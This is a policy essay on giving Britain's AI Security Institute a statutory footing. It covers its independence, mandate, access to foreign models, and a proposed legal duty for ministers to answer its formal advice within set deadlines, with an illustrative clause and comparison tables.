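All three designs risk capture by industry, in which a public body comes to serve the companies it watches. A legal right of access would reduce the dependence on developers' goodwill that Iyer (2024) describes in *From Safety to Innovation*, but many testers used to work for the developers and may want to return. A regulator also faces the problem Lord Young raised in June, that complicated rules favour large companies that can afford compliance departments. Those companies might then shape the rules to keep out smaller rivals.

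An institute's source of funding can also affect its independence. The Tony Blair Institute saw a strong case for exploring industry contributions to the cost of testing. A compulsory levy at a rate fixed in law would be fairly safe, but an institute that had to negotiate contributions each year would have a reason to avoid upsetting its largest payers.

The present arrangement is weakest on accountability to Parliament. By convention, British civil servants give evidence to committees on behalf of their ministers. In September 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, complained to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that the institute had left a meeting request unconfirmed for almost two months. AISI had then offered a date when MPs would be away for the party conferences. Byrne (2026) wrote in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* that this was "not the way we expect public institutions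 to work together with Parliament". The delay may have been just poor organisation in a busy summer, but no law obliged the institute to meet the committee. An act could require its head to appear every year and to send reports directly to Parliament.

Byrne's committee later recommended that ministers decide what risks society should accept, AISI supply the technical evidence, and a new regulator enforce the rules. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the regulator could pause dangerous training, delay or forbid a release, and suspend a service whose risks the developer could not control.

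Separating testing from licensing has an advantage over ControlAI's plan, because a body that had licensed a model on the strength of its own tests would find it awkward to announce later that they had missed something. A separate tester could report the mistake more freely. Separation would also let AISI keep working informally with developers, but only if the act limited what it had to pass to the regulator. Developers would treat AISI's engineers as inspectors if every finding went straight to the enforcers, but a regulator that received none would lack the government's best evidence. One compromise would be to let AISI keep early findings confidential while a developer fixed the problems, and require it to report any serious danger that remained at release.

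Lord Markham, a Conservative peer, doubted that a single regulator could cover every field that uses AI, from health to defence. This is a strong argument against one regulator for all uses of AI, but a weaker one against a regulator that supervises only a handful of developers, because hospital and financial regulators would still oversee their own fields.

### What the mandate should settle

Drafters would first have to decide which risks the institute covers. A closed list protects the subjects on it but may omit serious dangers that emerge later. A broad phrase such as "risks from advanced AI" lets ministers drop subjects they dislike. An act could list the core risks, including cyber-attacks, biological and chemical weapons and loss of human control, and let ministers add to the list but not shorten it. Whether bias belongs on the list is a political choice. Sector regulators already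 deal with some of it, but the Ada Lovelace Institute's objection in 2025 shows that people disagree about whether that is enough.

The act would also have to specify which systems the institute may examine. In a letter held by UK Parliament, Peter Kyle told the institute to test models "wherever they come from, open or closed". That instruction was sensible, but a successor could withdraw it, for instance to avoid offending a foreign government. The act should probably define the systems by what they can do and leave numerical thresholds to regulations. It should also cover models that a company uses internally before release. The business committee listed weak controls on internal use among its ten gaps, and several of the incidents of 2026 began in companies' own tests.

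Ministers would find it harder to suppress or ignore advice that others also receive. Tarassenko's bill would have had AISI advise Parliament as well as government. The Tony Blair Institute proposes adding sector regulators and the public, with protection for trade secrets. A hospital regulator told about a weakness in a widely used model could act on the warning even if the minister did nothing.

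The most valuable clause in the statute may be one that gives the institute the right to advise without being asked. Britain's vaccination committee can bind ministers only when they have asked for its recommendation, so they can avoid an unwelcome answer by not asking. An AI safety institute will often be the first part of government to learn of a danger, so ministers may not know what to ask about.

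Publication is the hardest part to draft because some findings could help attackers, developers have legitimate secrets, and AISI's staff work under strict non-disclosure agreements. A workable rule would let the institute decide what to publish and let a minister remove specific passages on security grounds. The published version would show that passages had been removed, and a committee of security-cleared MPs and peers could read the full text.

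The Tony Blair Institute suggests as a model the National Data Guardian, a single official who advises on the use of patients' data in England. A 2018 act created the post and requires health bodies to have regard to the guardian's guidance, while a separate regulator enforces data protection law. The example shows that a statutory adviser can stay small. But the Health Secretary appoints the guardian, so an institute that needed protection from ministers would require further safeguards, such as a fixed term for its head and a parliamentary vote on the appointment.

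### A country with few developers

The business committee notes that most developers of the leading models are outside Britain's jurisdiction, so even a legal right of access might not cover a model that an American laboratory has not yet released.

British researchers and MPs had anticipated this. In July 2026 academics told Parliament that the country could not rely on continued access to the most advanced systems, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). The next day, the Commons science committee warned in a report that Britain "may not be able to count even on its allies". Narayan made the same point in October, saying that a country dependent on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

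The Tony Blair Institute argued that restricting a model only in Britain would do little for safety. This is true of dangers that cross borders, since someone abroad could still use the model to design a weapon or attack a British hospital. But if an unreliable AI agent could shut down the systems of a hospital that uses it, keeping it out of British hospitals would protect their patients even if other countries used it.

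The paper also warned that demanding deep access, for instance to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), could encourage other governments to demand the same. Each additional copy would give thieves another target. A right to run tests on a developer's own servers would carry less risk and be enough for many evaluations.

AISI needs no permission to test open-weight models, which anyone can download, and it examined China's Kimi K3 with CAISI in July 2026. But AISI may get access to such a model only when it is released to the public, and by then no regulator can recall it. A British right of early access would be very hard to enforce against a Chinese company with no British office.

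Countries in this position have other ways to bargain. The Tony Blair Institute mentions withholding government contracts or access to national resources such as UK Biobank, a large collection of health data. Useful test results also give developers a reason to cooperate, since AISI finds flaws that their own staff have missed. Lord Young suggested writing common rules into trade agreements, starting with the United States.

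Governments could also accept one another's tests, which would save money and reduce the number of people handling secret models. The Tony Blair Institute recommended this in 2024. It looks riskier now, because British ministers would be relying on an American centre with a much smaller budget, and officials in Washington could stop it from publishing its results.

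## How should a duty to consider its advice be written?

Ministers already say they consider AISI's advice. When a peer raised the risks of superintelligent AI in the House of Lords, the minister called the institute's research "advice the Government listen to and take very seriously", according to Westminster Brief's record. A legal duty would replace that assurance with steps that Parliament or a court could check. No known proposal from 2025 or 2026 would oblige ministers to answer AISI, so drafters would have to borrow from other fields.

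A duty to respond is the natural starting point. A minister could privately meet a duty to have regard to the institute's advice, leaving Parliament nothing to read. Making the advice binding would effectively turn the institute into a regulator.

### Who owes the duty

An act that named a department could soon bind the wrong minister, since AISI changed departments within a few months in 2026. The usual drafting phrase, "the Secretary of State", would not cover the minister who normally runs the Cabinet Office, where AISI is now based. If the duty fell on ministers in general, each could leave the reply to another. The duty could not fall on the new cabinet committee on AI, because cabinet committees have no legal existence of their own.

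Placing the duty on the Prime Minister would give the advice the most prominence, but prime ministers are busy and hold few statutory powers themselves. A safer rule would have the Prime Minister designate one minister in writing to hold the duty, which would fall to the Prime Minister if nobody had been designated.

The duty should also apply to whoever has the power to act. The Commons business committee wants a new regulator, separate from AISI, to be able to delay or forbid a release. If Parliament created one, the minister would no longer make that decision, so the regulator would need to owe the same duty. The drawback is that the minister and the regulator might give contradictory replies to the same warning.

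Drafters can state that the minister need not follow the advice. In law, this meets the objection that the duty moves responsibility from elected politicians to technicians. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee insisted that decisions about which risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". A signed reply to the advice would even make responsibility clearer. According to the Society for Computers and Law, the committee believes the public is entitled to know who sets the limits and on what evidence.

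However the duty is worded, a nervous minister can still accept every warning and then blame the institute's engineers for the decision. British ministers used their vaccine advisers in this way when they refused a petition on the meningitis B vaccine in 2016.

### What counts as formal advice

AISI's staff talk to officials constantly, and a duty to answer every email or research paper would make the important warnings easy to miss. Limiting the duty to published reports would exclude many of the most serious findings, which are often secret. A workable rule would cover any document that the institute's head signs and marks as formal advice. The letter to Andy Burnham in November 2026 would have qualified, since AISI's two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, both signed it.

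If the duty applies only to advice labelled as formal, the head can avoid it by not using the label. A minister who did not want to reply publicly might ask the head to send an informal note instead. Even without pressure, staff might tone down a recommendation they expected the minister to reject. An act can make this harder by requiring the head to issue formal advice whenever the institute finds a risk above a set level. Staff who wanted to spare the minister a public reply would then have to misstate a test result, which most engineers would be much less willing to do than drop a recommendation.

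Separating findings from recommendations would also help. The American ozone case showed that a government can dismiss a bare recommendation as a difference of opinion about risk, but has to engage with a finding. The November letter is a good model for stating confidence. According to The Straits Times, it put "we believe, though remain highly uncertain" before its main conclusion that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them.

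These rules would reduce softening but not end it. Staff could still choose gentler tests, or describe a frightening result in dull language.

### What triggers the duty

Most British duties to consider advice attach to a decision, such as setting a carbon budget or reclassifying a drug. Such a duty would not work for AI releases, because no minister decides whether a developer may release a model in Britain. It would never have applied to Mythos or Fable. If Parliament gave ministers a power to stop releases, they could still avoid the duty by never considering whether to use that power.

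The trigger therefore has to be something the institute finds. Drafters could borrow a threshold from the emergency shutdown clause that Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron tabled, which appears in the UK Parliament's list of amendments. The clause defines a "catastrophic risk" as one with a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life. The bar is high because the clause would let ministers turn off data centres. Requiring a written reply is far less drastic, so "serious" would be a better word than "catastrophic" for this duty.

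The institute's head would have to judge whether a finding met the threshold, because a minister could always decide that it fell short. An anxious head might send too many warnings, but that is a milder problem than a warning nobody answered, and ministers could complain publicly about the number and quality of the warnings.

Release is also too late to be the only trigger for the duty. According to the business news site Inc. Russia's (2026) summary of the November letter, AI companies increasingly use their most powerful models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some of them. AISI might also learn of a danger from an accident or a near miss. The duty should therefore apply however the institute discovers a risk, and should cover general trends like the one in the November letter.

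The business committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee any action when a company's safety assessment differs from the government's. A reply would be most useful in these cases, because a minister who heard only from the company would have no reason to worry.

### How long the minister has

Reply periods in other fields run from two weeks to more than three months. By convention, parliamentary committees expect a reply within two months, the period given for responding to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The table applies these periods to an example in which an institute sends its warning ten days before a developer releases a model.

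| Who must reply, and to whom | Time allowed | When the reply would be due |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office, to its scientific panel | 2 weeks | 4 days after release |
| US Energy Secretary, to the nuclear safety board | 45 days | 35 days after release |
| British government, to a parliamentary committee | 2 months | About 50 days after release |
| US Transportation Secretary, to accident investigators | 90 days | 80 days after release |
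| British ministers, to the climate committee's progress report | About 107 days | About 97 days after release |

A ninety-day deadline for replying to advice makes little sense for an AI model, because every reply would come too late to affect the release, and thousands of companies may be using the model by the end of its first week. The same deadline is reasonable after an air crash, because investigators have usually spent months on their report and the recommendation concerns aircraft that will fly for decades.

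Ten days is only an example, and the real interval varies. If British testers had the 30 days that President Trump's June order allows for the American government, and needed 20 of them, ten would remain. No one has confirmed how long before launch AISI reported on Mythos and Fable. For an open-weight model, AISI may not get access until release.

A very short deadline for the whole reply could leave the minister too little time to hear from the developer, the National Cyber Security Centre and the companies that would use the model. Officials who had two days to answer every point would probably write a paragraph of standard phrases.

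A two-stage reply would separate the urgent part from the slow part:

1. Within 72 hours the minister acknowledges the advice and announces an interim decision, with the main reason for it. The decision might be to ask the developer to wait, to warn hospitals and power companies, or to do nothing for now.
2. Within 28 days the minister publishes full reasons, including an answer to each finding.

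In the example, the interim decision would come a week before the release, leaving time for the institute to point out a mistake and for the minister to change course. The full reasons would still appear 18 days after the release, but they would explain a decision the minister had already made, and she could correct it if the fuller review showed it was wrong.

The 72-hour deadline has a loose precedent. TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* records a Commons debate on an amendment that would have required the government's cyber incident team to pass technical information about AI-related incidents to AISI within that time. Setting the deadline in hours also matters because warnings can arrive at weekends. AISI dated its November letter on a Sunday, and Burnham answered it on the Monday. European air-accident law, which Britain kept after leaving the EU, already distinguishes an acknowledgement from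 a reasoned answer, for which it allows 90 days, though its acknowledgement only confirms receipt.

A minister could try to get around the arrangement by announcing that she would "keep the matter under review" and letting the release go ahead. The act should therefore treat the interim reply as a decision and require her to state in writing if she does not intend to intervene before the release. To prevent her from inventing better reasons later, the act should also require the full reply to identify any reason that was not in the interim reply, though it could add detail and new evidence.

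According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, claimed in October that a central monitoring service had cut the time taken to fix known weaknesses in government systems from 50 days to eight. Officials can evidently work in days when they have to, although deciding what to do about an AI model is harder than patching software.

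### Whether the reasons are public

A private reply to the institute would be quick and frank and would spare ministers embarrassment, but only a leak would reveal a bad answer. A reply laid before Parliament would reach MPs and, in practice, the public. The advice has to appear with the reply, since readers cannot judge one without the other. In November the AI Security Institute's letter became public because Burnham asked for it, and his office posted it on the government's website.

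Publication would give officials a reason to write formulaic replies. British ministers gave non-committal answers to nearly a third of the climate committee's recommendations on cutting emissions, and none of those answers broke the law. The best remedy is to specify what the reply must contain. The minister would have to accept or dispute each finding, and give evidence for any dispute. The minister would also have to accept or reject each recommendation, and say who will carry out the accepted ones and by what date. A non-committal answer would count as a rejection.

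Hansard records an exchange in June about Mythos and Fable in which a peer claimed that AISI had found weaknesses in the safeguards. The minister replied by describing the government's advice to companies. Under the rule above, the minister would also have had to accept or dispute the finding, and explain why advice to companies was enough to deal with it.

A skilled official could still fill in every heading and reveal very little. The US aviation regulator's reply on infant seats was useful because it contained an estimate that others could check, and no statute can make a minister provide one. The institute could publish a short note on whether a minister's reply dealt with its findings, so that non-specialists would at least know when it had not.

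### Who sees the secret part

Some of the institute's findings would help an attacker, and others rest on intelligence or on a developer's trade secrets. The minister could publish a censored version, which is simple, but nobody outside government could tell whether the censorship was honest. Publishing everything would be worse, but a confidential annex would let a small group of parliamentarians read the full text.

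Britain already has a suitable group, the Intelligence and Security Committee. Its nine members come from both Houses of Parliament and cannot be ministers. The Prime Minister nominates them after consulting the Leader of the Opposition, and each House then appoints the members drawn from it. Committee members read highly classified material and are bound by the Official Secrets Act.

Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, the committee oversees the spending, administration, policy and operations of MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, though it can examine operations only under certain conditions. It also oversees other government intelligence and security work listed in a memorandum that it agrees with the Prime Minister. The memorandum covers parts of the Cabinet Office, but whether it covers AISI is unconfirmed. The agencies and departments must give the committee the information it asks for unless a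 minister refuses on limited grounds, such as national security.

The committee reports to Parliament at least once a year. It must first send each report to the Prime Minister, who can have passages removed if they would harm the agencies' work. The committee must disclose any removals in the report, and it can send a separate report on the secret matters to the Prime Minister alone.

A closed annex could use these powers as follows:

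1. The institute divides its advice into an open part and a closed part, and the minister replies in the same two parts.
2. The published documents mark each place where a passage has gone into the closed part.
3. The minister sends the complete advice and reply to the committee on the day the open parts appear.
4. The committee can question the minister and the institute's head in private.
5. If it thinks the reply inadequate, it can tell Parliament so without revealing the secret.

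The act would need to entitle the committee to receive the annex without asking, because a minister could refuse a request and the committee might not know there was anything to request. The act would also have to let AISI share developers' confidential information with the committee, which the institute's non-disclosure agreements might otherwise prevent.

The committee could not make a minister act or reply again. It can also be slow or unavailable. It sent Boris Johnson its report on Russia in October 2019, and he did not clear it for publication before the general election that December. The committee then had no members until July 2020, when it published the report. The act could name a substitute for annexes that arrive in such a gap, such as the chair of the Commons business committee, but that person would also need access to secret material.

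### What happens in an emergency

A minister responding to an AI agent's attack on a power company should not have to stop to write a reply to the institute's advice. The law could suspend the duty in emergencies, which is simple but invites ministers to call awkward cases emergencies. It could instead allow a shorter consultation. British drugs law, for example, lets a Home Secretary who needs an urgent temporary ban consult only the advisory council's chair.

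The shutdown clauses of 2026 let the minister act first and report the reasons to Parliament within seven days. Sobel's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* would also have both Houses debate the report as soon as practicable. If officials had shut down an operator's premises or systems to deal with an offence, the operator could ask the High Court to cancel the requirements or award compensation.

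Seven days is a sensible limit, and the institute could give its advice by telephone and confirm it in writing later. The exception should cover only ministers who act, because a minister who shuts down a system at night has a good reason to write the explanation afterwards. The 72-hour limit should still apply to a minister who decides to do nothing, since they have time to record that decision.

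### Who enforces it

Enforcing the duty through Parliament is the cheapest option and costs almost nothing. If a reply is late, the institute's head could notify both Houses, and a committee could call the minister to explain. The Chief Coroner for England and Wales does something similar by publishing the names of organisations that fail to answer coroners' warnings on time. But a minister whose government has a large majority may be able to tolerate the embarrassment.

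The threat of court action is stronger, but it invites the objection that the duty would lead to litigation and delay. Careful drafting can address most of the concern about delay. A duty to respond need not hold up decisions, so a developer could proceed with a release, and a minister could restrict one, while officials were still writing the reply. The act could also provide that a late or poor reply does not by itself invalidate the minister's decision. A campaign group could then get a court to order a proper reply, but a developer could not overturn a restriction just because the reply was late or poor.

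With that protection, however, a claimant who proved that the reply was worthless might win only a better-written one. The ordinary remedies should still be available when a minister never considered the advice at all, because otherwise the duty would lose most of its force.

Drafting cannot prevent lawsuits altogether. British judges are reluctant to accept that Parliament has excluded judicial review, and in 2019 the Supreme Court held that a clause that appeared to protect a surveillance tribunal's decisions from review did not do so. A developer that loses money because of a restriction will probably sue whether or not the minister had a duty to reply to anyone.

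### An illustrative clause

The clause in the left-hand column is the author's illustration, and no legislator has proposed it. It would need a definition of advanced AI and work by a parliamentary drafter before it could become law.

| Text | Why it is there |
|---|---|
| (1) If the Institute finds that an advanced AI system, or a trend in advanced AI, poses a serious risk to life, national security or essential services, its head must send the responsible Minister signed formal advice. | "Must" makes it harder to soften or withhold a warning. "Trend" covers general warnings like the November letter, and no release or ministerial decision is needed. |
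| (2) The advice must state separately the findings, the Institute's confidence in them, and any recommendations. | The Minister has to deal with the evidence as well as the proposal. |
| (3) The Minister must consider the advice and, within 72 hours of receiving it, send the Institute an interim decision and the main reason for it. | The decision comes while it can still matter. "No action" is allowed, but silence is not. |
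| (4) Within 28 days of receiving the advice, the Minister must publish it with a full reply that accepts or rejects each finding and recommendation and gives reasons. | Officials get time to consult others. A vague answer does not comply. |
| (5) The reply must give a date for each action the Minister accepts, and identify any reason not given under (3). | Accepting advice creates a promise that others can track, and later excuses are visible. |
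| (6) The Minister may leave out only what would endanger security or reveal a trade secret, must mark each omission, and must send the full text to the Intelligence and Security Committee on the day of publication. | Somebody outside government can check whether the secrecy was justified. |
| (7) In an emergency the Minister may act before receiving advice or replying, but must publish the reasons within seven days, subject to (6). | The exception helps a Minister who acts and does nothing for one who does not. |
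| (8) If a reply is late, the head must notify both Houses of Parliament. A late or inadequate reply does not by itself invalidate a decision. | Parliament learns of a breach without a lawsuit, and a court can still order a reply. |
| (9) The Minister need not follow the advice. | Elected politicians keep the decision. |
| (10) "The Institute" means the AI Security Institute or any body that takes over its functions. "The responsible Minister" means the minister whom the Prime Minister designates in writing or, if there is none, the Prime Minister. | Renaming AISI or moving it to another department does not end the duty. |

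The numbers are matters of judgement. A government that found 28 days too short for advice on a broad trend could ask Parliament for longer. But an unlimited right to extend the deadline would repeat the weakness in the EU's alert procedure.

### How recent proposals compare

| Proposal | What it would require | Deadline | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative clause | The minister considers and answers the institute's formal advice | 72 hours, then 28 days | Published, with a closed annex |
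| Lord Birt's amendment | The minister "must consider any recommendations" from a new cyber office | None | None |
| Baroness Kidron's amendment on digital sovereignty | The minister consults AISI and three other bodies | None | None |
| Sobel's shutdown clause | The minister explains a shutdown to Parliament, with no role for an adviser | 7 days | Laid before Parliament |
| Commons amendment on incidents | The cyber incident team shares technical information with AISI | 72 hours | None |
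| H.R. 9363, in the United States | The White House includes CAISI's director in policy discussions | None | None |

Lord Birt's wording comes closest to a duty to consider, and Sobel's to a duty to give reasons. Combining the two and replacing the proposed cyber office with AISI would produce much of the illustrative clause. Sobel's text would also require councils and other public authorities to have regard to guidance from the minister, but the minister would owe no such duty to AISI.

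Proposals outside these bills are even looser. In *Keep Australians safe*, the Australian Government expects its institute's insights to "support ministers, portfolio agencies and regulators", but the document mentions no duty on any of them to reply. Burnham's four principles for an international agreement would have developers disclose risks and let independent experts check their work, but none would commit a government to answer those experts.

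### Packing the institute, and starving it

A minister who has to answer the institute in public has a reason to appoint a loyalist to run it, and no wording about replies can prevent this. If a loyalist head finds no serious risks, the minister will comply with the clause without ever receiving formal advice. The dismissals from the American vaccine committee suggest that a stronger duty may make ministers more tempted to appoint loyalists. Other parts of the act have to protect against this, chiefly the rules on appointing and dismissing the head. Regular publication of test methods and results would also help, because outside researchers could notice if the institute stopped looking for certain dangers.

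A duty to respond to advice has no effect if the institute has no test results to base advice on. Ministers could cause this by cutting the testing budget, and a developer or a foreign government could cause it by withholding a model. British testers had no results of their own on Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 while no organisation outside the United States had access to it, so a minister under even the strictest duty to respond would have had nothing to answer.
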